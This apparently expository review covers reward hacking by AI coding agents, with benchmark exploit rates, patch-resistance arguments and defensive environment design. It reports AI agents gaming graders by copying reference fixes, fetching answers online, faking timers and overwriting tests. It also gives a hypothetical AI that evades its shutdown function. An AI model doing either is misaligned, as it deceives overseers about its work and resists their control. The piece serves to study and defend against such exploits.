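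The researchers also varied how much a trained model could reason before answering. All six models in this comparison exploited their tasks more often at the high reasoning level than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less exploitation. Two Claude models exploited their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Longer reasoning therefore seems to matter much less than the model's training.

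*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. An honest solution is always possible, but there are also shortcuts, such as a stray file of precomputed answers. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, took shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%. The rate was 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which came from the same base model but went straight into reinforcement learning.

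R1-Zero's rate is about 23 times V3's, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase of only 56% between V3 and a different reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Both benchmarks show an increase, but they give little indication of its general size. Thaman also points out that V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

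### Harder and longer tasks

Thaman tested 13 models on standard tasks and on harder versions of them. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but allowed the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. These are the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
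|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models. This is good evidence for the payoff argument, because honest work became harder while the exploits stayed the same. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but they suggest that an exploit rate of zero on easy tasks may not hold on hard ones.

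How often a model cheated was only weakly related to how many tasks it completed correctly. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two columns for standard tasks is about 0.26. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share correctly, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks.

Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification. Models usually described the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. In one case, a model found a folder next to the logs and reasoned that it probably held precomputed summaries, which would be quicker to check than the logs. This looks more like planning than habit, though written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its decision.

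Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps needed the results of earlier ones. Exploitation was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five and then levelled off. Thaman suggests that the jump occurs because the fifth step is the first one whose result the agent can't check. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass may have more reason to take a shortcut.

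A longer chain also gives an agent more chances to cheat. If an agent had the same 1.7% chance of cheating at every step, about 3% of two-step chains, 8% of five-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains would contain an exploit. That is a steady rise, whereas Thaman's results show a jump followed by a plateau, so the extra chances don't fully explain them. But each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, so a rate of 8.1% is about five chains out of 65, which is too few to be confident about where the jump occurs.

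All these rates depend on the shortcuts that Thaman left available. When Thaman made the environment harder to exploit, the rates fell sharply.

### Rates across model generations

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 runs, all of which had passed, to see how the agent had earned the pass. The runs came from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. One language model judged each run, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and another settled any disagreement. A run counted as a confirmed violation only if it contained a concrete exploit that bore on the grade, with evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all of those.

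The largest changes between generations were on SWE-Bench Pro, using the original version in which later commits could remain in the project's history.

| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
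| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

The violation rate rose steeply from the first model to the second in each family, then fell with the third. The second models also exploited tasks that their predecessors had not. Claude Fable 5 committed violations on 25 tasks where Claude Opus 4.7 had none, while the reverse was true of only one task.

Part of the fall could come from Luo and colleagues counting only tasks that a model passed. If a model stops copying a fix and then fails the task, that task drops out of its rate. To check this, they looked at the 36 tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 passed and found that Claude Fable 5 had committed violations on 24 of them, or 66.7%. The fall from 66.7% to 11.1% is still very large.

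A harder problem is that the models may have had different opportunities. Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to the network or to later commits, and they say a change in access may have contributed to the fall in exploits. Most of the fall was in exploits of project history, the kind that a change in access would prevent. Across all five benchmarks in the study, these fell from 33 to 7 between the two Claude Fable models and from 84 to 1 between the two newer GPT models. Luo and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to better alignment, meaning a closer match between the models' behaviour and what their developers intend.

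The rise in the violation rate from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5 may be larger than it looks. Claude Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task while the other five models had one, and a single bad pass was enough to mark a task as a violation, so its rate may be inflated. GPT-5.1 Codex had few confirmed violations, but its low rate doesn't mean that it did nearly all of the tasks properly, because the judges found another 29 of its passes unearned but didn't have enough evidence of a deliberate exploit.

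The violation rate depended as much on the benchmark as on the model. Claude Fable 5 had a rate of 73% on SWE-Bench Pro, but 10% on a benchmark that asks agents to write tests, 1.5% on a command-line benchmark, and zero on one for online tool use. In this data, a high rate seems to require a route as easy and rewarding as a stored fix.

Exploits can also hide progress. Claude Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed only 36, which looks like a decline. Excluding passes with confirmed violations, the totals are 13 and 32. Claude Fable 5 might have solved some of the excluded tasks honestly if it had tried, so 13 may understate its ability. But a developer who compared only the pass rates would have wrongly concluded that Claude Fable 5 solved more tasks honestly.

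### Whether more capable models exploit more

Other comparisons are just as mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor found more exploitation by more capable models, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models tests that no honest solution can pass, found a similar pattern except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which covers longer coding tasks, found less exploitation by more capable models. The news site CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that its researchers suspect training techniques are responsible.

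The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

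OpenAI and Anthropic developed the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available to the public, had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate suggests that greater capability does not reliably increase exploitation.

More capable models do not always exploit more. Capability makes both exploits and honest work easier, and training can strengthen or weaken the tendency to cheat. Models of similar ability differ in how often they exploit, which suggests that training often matters more than capability.

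The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that more capable models can exploit routes that weaker ones can't. Rogero describes an Anthropic investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of web research. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Anthropic documented two successes and 16 failures. A less capable model would be unlikely to get that far. Exploits can therefore become more elaborate even as the exploit rate falls.

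Low rates in tests may also overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere, if it recognises that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few cases in which models mentioned that they might be in a test, but for most of the models the researchers could see only part of the reasoning. None of these benchmarks can rule out that models behaved better because they recognised the test.

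Even if a finished model uses exploits in only 0.8% of runs, that may be often enough for further training to reinforce them. If every exploit took the same form and the grader always accepted it, a training step of 256 runs would reward the exploit about twice. That is slightly above the lowest level at which an exploit took hold in the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues. However, that level comes from one small model trained for 300 steps, so it is not a general threshold, and in practice the 0.8% would probably include several different exploits.

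## Why blocking one exploit often leads to another

Designers can block an exploit by banning the behaviour, deducting points for it or removing whatever made it possible. But the agent still optimises the same score, so it takes the best option that remains, which may be another exploit.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

If programmers penalise the plan that an AI ranks highest, the AI may switch to the most similar plan that escapes the penalty, because that plan probably shares whatever made the first one score well. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in an article of the same name on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment.

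Suppose honest work is worth 2 to an agent, an exploit is worth 7.5, and three variations on the exploit are worth 7.4, 7 and 6. If the designers block the original, the agent switches to the 7.4 variation and loses only 0.1. It returns to honest work only once the designers have blocked all four exploits.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers deduct 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, so it tries to work out how to invent one that isn't on the list. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back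 to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing its goals, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

An AI can gain new options whenever it becomes more capable, so a period without exploits after a patch may mean only that the AI has not yet thought of the next one.

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold together. First, the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which a similar option would meet the same criterion. Second, it works in a domain so rich that no one can be sure they have described all the similar options. Third, its programmers can't specify exactly what they want.

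Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. Programmers who forbid a program to play in the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess has far too many positions to check, so it meets the second condition, but it doesn't meet the third. A chess program can test for checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning. The bug-fixing task meets all three conditions. Planning or training favours whatever passes the tests, the agent can run more commands than anyone could list, and no exact test distinguishes a repair the agent worked out from one it copied.

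### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a patch-resistant problem as one where most simple solutions would only move the difficulty somewhere else. Such a problem may still have a solution, but probably not an easy one.

Blocking one exploit often leads to another, partly because the unwanted behaviour helps with almost any goal. Suppose programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more by staying on. The programmers penalise the deletion, so the AI writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds a separate system to continue its work. New exploits also appear because what people want is complicated, so every simple description of it leaves something out.

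The same article gives a historical example of a problem that was eventually solved. AI researchers once used logical rules to reason about cases such as a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. They had to add more and more exceptions until they developed causal models, which represent how the two causes combine and so don't need special cases. Repeated failures can therefore indicate that designers need a different kind of solution. Arbital argues that an equally compact solution is unlikely for human values because they consist of many independent parts.

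In a comment on the article about unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano agreed with most of the reasoning but saw it as an objection to one kind of design. He thought a system that maximises something while avoiding a list of bad ways to get it looked "totally doomed" for many reasons, and he doubted that anyone would ever build one. In his view, people who can't define what they want should build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that advanced agents, including those designed to act on human approval, will probably end up searching a rich space for a maximum anyway.

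Christiano's design advice seems sound, but his forecast doesn't fit how developers now train coding agents. They reward the agent for passing tests and block particular ways of passing, which is very close to the design he thought nobody would use.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the list of forbidden colours grows. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat these patches as examples and infer the rule behind them, which is not to break vases. He hopes that a wide enough range of patches, including ones like "Don't vacuum the cat", might let an AI infer restrictions nobody had mentioned, such as not imprisoning small children.

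Several rules may fit the same patches. One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which helps because "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest conclusion for it to draw may be that its goal is to get the button pressed. Similarly, a coding agent that loses points whenever a monitor catches it copying a fix could learn either not to copy fixes or not to get caught, since both rules fit the examples. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with his post, but did not explain why.

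### A wargame that changed its rules

An early real case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford to discover new rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame *Traveller*. Each entrant had a trillion credits to spend on ships, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had 50 design parameters with about ten possible values each (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983), so roughly 10⁵⁰ designs were possible.

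The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships, and most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko won the tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

Eurisko's fleet exploited quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

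The organisers changed the rules. They prohibited repairs to damaged ships, which had allowed a player with one almost unhittable ship to restart a losing battle. Lenat (1983) adds in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that they also banned a type of fighter that flew itself into battle and then dropped the extra equipment, and stopped damaged warships from instantly trading places with ships held in reserve. Eurisko designed a new fleet and won again in 1982. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

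The second fleet differed greatly from the first. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. Eurisko had kept some general design principles, such as that the best designs were nearly but not quite extreme, and these led it to exploit a different part of the rules. The next exploit therefore need not resemble the last, and organisers who had checked only for slow, armoured ships would have missed the second fleet.

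Lenat and Eurisko won together. Lenat reviewed the program's work after every 12 hours or so of running, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. The essay *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* argues that even this probably overstates the program's share. The split matters much less for the argument about patches than for Eurisko's reputation, because the person and the program, searching together, still found gaps after the organisers had changed the rules.

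### Laws, loopholes and purposes

Legislators have the same problem, because a law's thresholds and exceptions only partly express its purpose. In the United States, for example, makers of brand-name drugs could use their patents to obtain several 30-month delays to a cheaper generic version, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. Some also paid generic makers to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that such payments could violate competition law. Bills against "product hopping", another tactic for delaying generic competition, had not passed in 2026.

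Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes like these when trained only to score well. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations with the historical fixes removed. The model wrote plans in ordinary language, and a second model determined the results and scored them. After each round, the researchers added patches to the rules based on the successful exploits, and plans that violated a patch received no reward. In the historical systems, the model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the real fixes. In the drug-patent system, it found the first two loopholes in the same order that the real authorities had addressed them.

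The researchers continued training and patching for 100 rounds on five of the historical systems, and the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. Many of the patches addressed the wording of an exploit rather than how it worked. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the model kept the same mechanism and reworded the exploit to comply with the patches.

Raising the penalties didn't help much either, because a larger penalty has no effect on a plan that never triggers it. When the researchers multiplied the negative terms in the score by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them.

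These results may overstate how badly patching works. The highest scores mostly came early, so later loopholes may have been worth less. Training also ranked the plans in each batch against each other, so a weak loophole could earn a good reward if the other plans were worse. Finally, a language model wrote the patches, whereas a real regulator could have consulted experts or redesigned the whole rule.

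Many countries' tax laws include a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which targets the purpose of a scheme instead of its form. It lets the authorities cancel a tax saving even if the arrangement complies with every specific provision. Australia's rule, which dates from 1981, applies when someone's sole or dominant purpose in entering a scheme was to obtain the tax benefit. Under a rule like this, changing the details of a scheme doesn't protect it if its purpose stays the same. The drawback is that someone has to judge the purpose afterwards, and honest taxpayers can't always predict the verdict.

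The equivalent for a coding agent is an instruction not to obtain the reference solution by any means. Armstrong wanted agents to infer this kind of general rule from patches, but even stating it outright is not enough. *AuraForge* (2026) reports a test of 26 combinations of agent software and model, all explicitly told not to retrieve the reference solution. The agents had access to the project's history and the network, and they retrieved the solution in 16% of 5,174 runs. One model did so in 40% of its runs. An anti-avoidance rule works because the authorities can take back the tax saving. The instruction would need similar enforcement, such as a reviewer who reads each run and cancels the score if the agent copied the solution.

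### Closing a route and closing a channel

Designers who don't want to rely on an agent's restraint can remove what the exploit needs, but this may close one route while leaving its channel open. Luo and colleagues use *route closure* to mean that repeating the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information, and *empirical channel closure* to mean that no fresh attempt by an agent reaches that information by any route. Empirical channel closure is tested only with particular agents and a limited number of attempts, so it doesn't prove that the information is out of reach.

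The researchers repaired three tasks to show the difference. In the first, from SWE-Bench Pro, an agent had copied the official fix for the software project Ansible from the stored history. After the researchers removed the later history, the command the agent had used failed, and fresh agents passed honestly. The task's settings also contained a command that mentioned the official fix, but the software running the task never executed it, so deleting it would have looked like a repair without changing anything.

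The second task asked agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded an existing description, but from different places, so blocking one address would not have stopped all three. The researchers blocked the network instead. No later attempt reached the description, and only one of nine fresh attempts passed, so the repaired task was still possible but much harder than the original scores had suggested.

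In the third case, a repair removed a hidden test from the project's history but left a readable copy elsewhere in the environment. The repair appeared to work because the old exploit failed, but one of seven fresh attempts found the other copy. After the researchers deleted that copy, two models made further attempts. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the test.

However, a few clean attempts are weak evidence that no other copy remains. If an agent has a one in seven chance of finding another copy on each attempt, eight attempts will all miss it 29% of the time. It takes 20 attempts to bring that figure below 5%.

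Software environments often contain several copies of an answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that took existing code from a project's history, a folder of build outputs and a parallel source directory. Agents in the *AuraForge* test also found installed copies of the project, including some that belonged to the software running the agent. A designer who deletes only the history may therefore leave the same code in three other places.

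Alibaba's developers ran into this problem while training the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), they had removed the branches, tags and links to online copies that agents could use to find later fixes. Later in training, agents learned to restore the link to GitHub or download the project again. Agents needed the network to read documentation and install packages, so instead of disabling it, the developers blocked any command that contained both a link to the repository and a word associated with network access, such as *git*, *curl* or *wget*. The agent received a message explaining what it was not allowed to do.

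The developers inspected runs by hand and concluded that the new rule effectively eliminated the behaviour. This is useful evidence because they looked at what agents did under the rule instead of only retrying the old exploit. But they gave no figures, and the result covers only one model at one stage of training. The channel itself is also still open. The rule recognises only certain words, so it would miss an agent that used a package manager to install a newer release that includes the fix.

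### Attackers and repairers

Designers can look for the next exploit before an agent in training finds it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automate this search with three roles. A hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

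The method was tested on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The grader checks each program's output and measures its speed. An agent could replace the timer with one that always returned zero, which made any program appear infinitely fast. In a subtler exploit, the agent slowed down the reference program used for comparison and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

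The hacker and fixer both used Gemini 3 Flash. To test the repaired grader, the researchers gave a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15 publicly reported exploit strategies and had it make 133 attacks. The success rate fell from 62% to 0%. They tested only one task, but all tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same grader. The fixers also shared their repairs, and the final grader for the tested task included code from 13 others.

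The grader that came straight out of the loop also rejected every honest solution in the test, which qualifies the 0% figure. To save effort, the researchers had used a fixed reference program as the solver. That program didn't use a standard method of submitting code that most honest solutions needed, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. After the researchers had the fixer relax the excessive restrictions, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and still rejected every attack.

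When the researchers applied the same relaxation to the grader from the fifth round, attack success rose from 5% to 41%, because much of that grader's apparent security had come from rejecting nearly everything. By the eighth round, the relaxed grader rejected all the attacks and still accepted honest work.

Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a more varied collection of command-line tasks. Success with known exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and success without hints from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, the fixer added a check that blocked fake results but also rejected legitimate variations on the expected method.

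In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method by first moving the grader into a separate environment and copying over only the agent's expected outputs. They also checked every repair against earlier honest solutions and a new honest attempt. The results below, for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, are shares of all attempts.

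| State of the grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without hints | Attacks that succeed with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader more than halved the success of attacks made without hints, without reducing honest passes. It did little against attackers who could read the grader's code, because they could still design outputs to fool it.

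One task in this study closely followed Yudkowsky's pattern. The agent had to repair a fault in the astronomy library Astropy, and the hacker replaced the real tests with its own. When the fixer supplied protected tests, the hacker disabled the function that compared their results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote it. After the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests, the hacker switched to inventing answers, skipping tests and ending the program early.

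Patching did eventually work in this case, at least against the attacker tested. Claude Opus 5, with access to the grader's code, failed in all three attempts against the final version. It succeeded in all three against a version the researchers had repaired only once, using a batch of attacks collected in advance. That batch could not include exploits of the repaired version, because that version did not exist when the attacks were collected.

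### When patching converges

Designers can expect to finish patching only if each patch closes more exploits than it opens on average. Suppose an environment has 20 exploits, and each patch closes one and opens an average of 0.5 new ones. Designers should expect to need 20 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 40 patches. If each patch opens an average of 0.9 new exploits, they should expect to need 200. Lenat's account suggests that patches to the 1982 tournament rules opened at least as many exploits as they closed.

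Closing a channel reduces the number of patches needed because one patch removes several exploits. If each patch closes five exploits and opens 0.9 on average, about five patches are enough. KernelBench suited this approach because its tasks shared a grader and many exploits depended on the same few weaknesses. Terminal Bench has more varied tasks. A single task can also have several unrelated exploits. In one task from SETA, another collection of command-line tasks, the agent had to set up a virtual display. Agents passed by installing fake packages, starting a fake process or replacing the program that reported the display's settings. A check for only one of these exploits would have left the others open.

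When patching leaves one attacker unable to find new exploits, other attackers may still succeed. Zhong and colleagues ran a loop in which a hacker attacked a grader and fixers repaired it. In one version, the hacker couldn't read the grader's code and the fixers didn't share repairs. The loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found nothing more. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 52% of attacks when given known exploits, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% without hints, the same rate as before the repairs. Hackers that could read the code kept finding new exploits for much longer, which led to better repairs.

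An attacker's knowledge of the grader makes a similar difference after repairs are finished. On the version of KernelBench that Zeng and colleagues hardened, three strong models succeeded in 0% to 1.9% of attacks without hints, but in 44% to 81% when they could read the grader's code. Keeping that code secret may protect a grader that still has many faults, but only until an agent reads the code or works out the faults for itself.

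Some tasks can't be fixed by patching the tests. One Terminal Bench task required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover the contents. From inside the test environment, the result looked the same as an ordinary deletion, so the designers would have had to change what the grader could observe.

Later rounds of repair also bring smaller gains against some attacks. Between the fifth and fifteenth rounds on Terminal Bench, the success rate of attacks without hints fell by only one percentage point. Removing the checks that protected honest work would have reduced it to 7.5%, but honest passes would have fallen from 91% to 71%. A designer can always stop more exploits by rejecting more solutions, so a low attack success rate means little without the honest pass rate.

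For these reasons, Yudkowsky prefers to let an AI choose from a list of approved strategies rather than from everything its designers haven't yet banned. Where designers rely on patches, Zhong and colleagues suggest updating the hacker as models improve, because a hacker from the same generation as the agent is likely to find the same exploits.

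## Restricting access while the work can still be done

Yudkowsky prefers a list of approved strategies, and computer security engineers have likewise long found it safer to list what a program may do than what it may not. A designer who restricts a coding agent this way can close many unintended routes at once, but may also remove files and tools the agent needs for legitimate work.

### Least privilege

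*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for protecting information on shared computers, including *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the access it needs for its job. A program that prints address labels, for example, would be able to read the addresses but not the payroll, so the payroll would be safe even if the program were faulty or malicious.

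Another principle is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Engineers call a list of permitted things an *allowlist*. The alternative is a *denylist*, which blocks the things it names and permits everything else. If a designer leaves something off an allowlist, a legitimate program stops working and its users complain, whereas a gap in a denylist may go unnoticed until someone misuses it, because everything seems to work. An optimiser is more likely than an ordinary program to find that gap.

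Omissions from an allowlist can go unnoticed too, because an agent in training doesn't report the missing access. It fails the task and scores zero, and the designer may conclude that the task was hard.

Thaman applied least privilege to files in a hardened version of the benchmark of tool-using agents. The agent sees only three folders. The first holds the inputs for the current step and is read-only. The agent writes its answer in the second, the only one the grader checks, and can use the third for rough work.

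### Confinement and covert channels

Restricting access to a file isn't enough if its contents can reach the agent in some other way. Butler Lampson described a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer lets somebody else's program calculate her taxes. The program has to read her income, but she doesn't want it to pass the figure on to the program's owner. Saltzer and Schroeder define *confinement* as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the information.

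The program could save the figure in a file, send it in a message or hide it in the bill. Lampson also described *covert channels*, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, the program could alternate between heavy and light use of the computer in a pattern, while a second program measured how fast it was itself running. At one bit per second, sending a nine-digit number would take about 30 seconds.

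Designers want to keep the grader's secret information from a coding agent, but error messages, file names and running times can all unintentionally reveal part of it.

### Swapping the answer key

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a system without such leaks in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. A designer can test for this with a coding agent by keeping the task and the agent's commands the same, replacing the hidden answer key with a different one, and checking whether anything the agent observes changes.

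Let *O*(*a*, *k*) be everything the agent observes when it issues the sequence of commands *a* and the hidden key is *k*. Noninterference requires that

*O*(*a*, *k*) = *O*(*a*, *k*′)

for every sequence of commands and every pair of keys. If the environment uses random numbers, the designer has to use the same ones in both runs.

When this condition holds, the key has no value of information, because the agent would act the same way whichever key was in place. The agent may still score well by working out the answers itself, unless the key is random. On a test of 400 questions with four options each, an agent marked against a random key should get about 100 right, however much it knows. The chance of getting 130 or more right by luck is less than one in a thousand, so such a score would be strong evidence of a leak.

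In the bug-fixing task, the designer could replace the official fix and the hidden tests with dummy versions. If this changes the project history that the agent can see, the history is leaking information about the fix or the tests.

Leaks of this kind are common. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. Of these, 60 gave the model some form of the reference answer, most often in the feedback on its work. One environment returned the name and result of every hidden test after each failed submission. The repaired environments return only scores, counts and whether the answer was correct.

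A designer can also reverse the test to look for influence routes, by keeping the agent's submission the same, varying everything else the agent does, and checking whether the grade changes. If planting a false results file changes the grade, the agent can influence the grader.

Both tests have limits. Noninterference covers every sequence of commands, but a designer can try only some. The comparison also misses anything the designer doesn't record, such as the radio signals that Bird and Layzell's circuits picked up. Strict noninterference would also prevent the agent from learning its score, because the score depends on the key. Where an agent needs feedback, the designer can only limit how much the feedback reveals.

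Even an environment that passed both tests could reward the wrong thing. In one of the Avalon-M1 environments, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest attempt's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Restricting access would not have helped, because the agents needed no hidden information. In such cases, designers should instead change the scoring so that a constant answer earns about zero.

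### Removing the answer

The simplest way to protect an answer is to keep it out of the agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment where it works. Zarov and colleagues store reference answers on a separate server. Their system adds hidden tests to the sandbox only when the agent submits its solution, and deletes them afterwards. They also rebuilt each project's history so that the agent could not reach anything later than the task's starting point. In one collection of 2,698 coding tasks, the finished implementation had still been on the project's main branch in 519.

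Leaving such material in place can badly distort training. *Maco-RL* reports that in an early training run, models copied exposed code in about 12% of all attempts at one type of coding task, but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward and were therefore reinforced. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified.

Agents can also find answers outside the project's code. At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agents taking a cybersecurity test found a solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

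Designers can't delete what a model memorised during its original training. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues found that agents won 61.8% of their bets, although well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%, which they consider consistent with the model having memorised results. In a catastrophe-insurance simulator, they addressed the same problem by altering historical storm records so that a model couldn't identify the season. This works when the exact facts don't matter to the task. Disguising a real bug in a well-known project would be harder.

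### Keeping the grader out of reach

Many agents have full control of their sandbox, so they can alter any program in it, including one that checks for tampering. A second program that checks the first doesn't help, because the agent can alter that one too. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. A server outside it fetches a list of the tools and graded files, showing when each was last changed, and compares this with a list from before the agent started.

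A grader outside the sandbox still has to run the agent's code somewhere. If it ran the code on the server that holds the reference answers, the code might be able to read them, so Zarov and colleagues rejected that arrangement. It is safer to run the code in isolation and compare its output with the answers elsewhere.

Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. One environment asked agents to write a database server in Rust. An agent submitted a Rust program that only started a Python server. The isolation that should have prevented this had never worked, and the grader had silently run every submission with full access to the machine.

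Reporting an error whenever isolation failed would have created another exploit, because an agent with a bad grade coming could break the isolation on purpose and get no grade instead. The researchers instead record the failure and rely mainly on checks they make before the program runs. For Rust, these checks reject any program that can start another one. The researchers also removed Python from the sandbox.

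### Allowing only listed network destinations

Removing an answer from the sandbox achieves little if the agent can download it. After Zarov and colleagues cleaned the project histories in one set of coding tasks, agents fetched the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Some tasks require installing software or downloading models, so the researchers couldn't close this route by cutting off the network. Instead, they made all network requests pass through a program outside the sandbox. The program checks each request against a list of rules that allow or deny particular sites, pages and kinds of request, and refuses anything that no rule covers. The rules can be loose while the environment is being prepared and become stricter before the agent's first command. The program gives the reason for a refusal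 immediately, so an honest agent doesn't waste time waiting for a reply.

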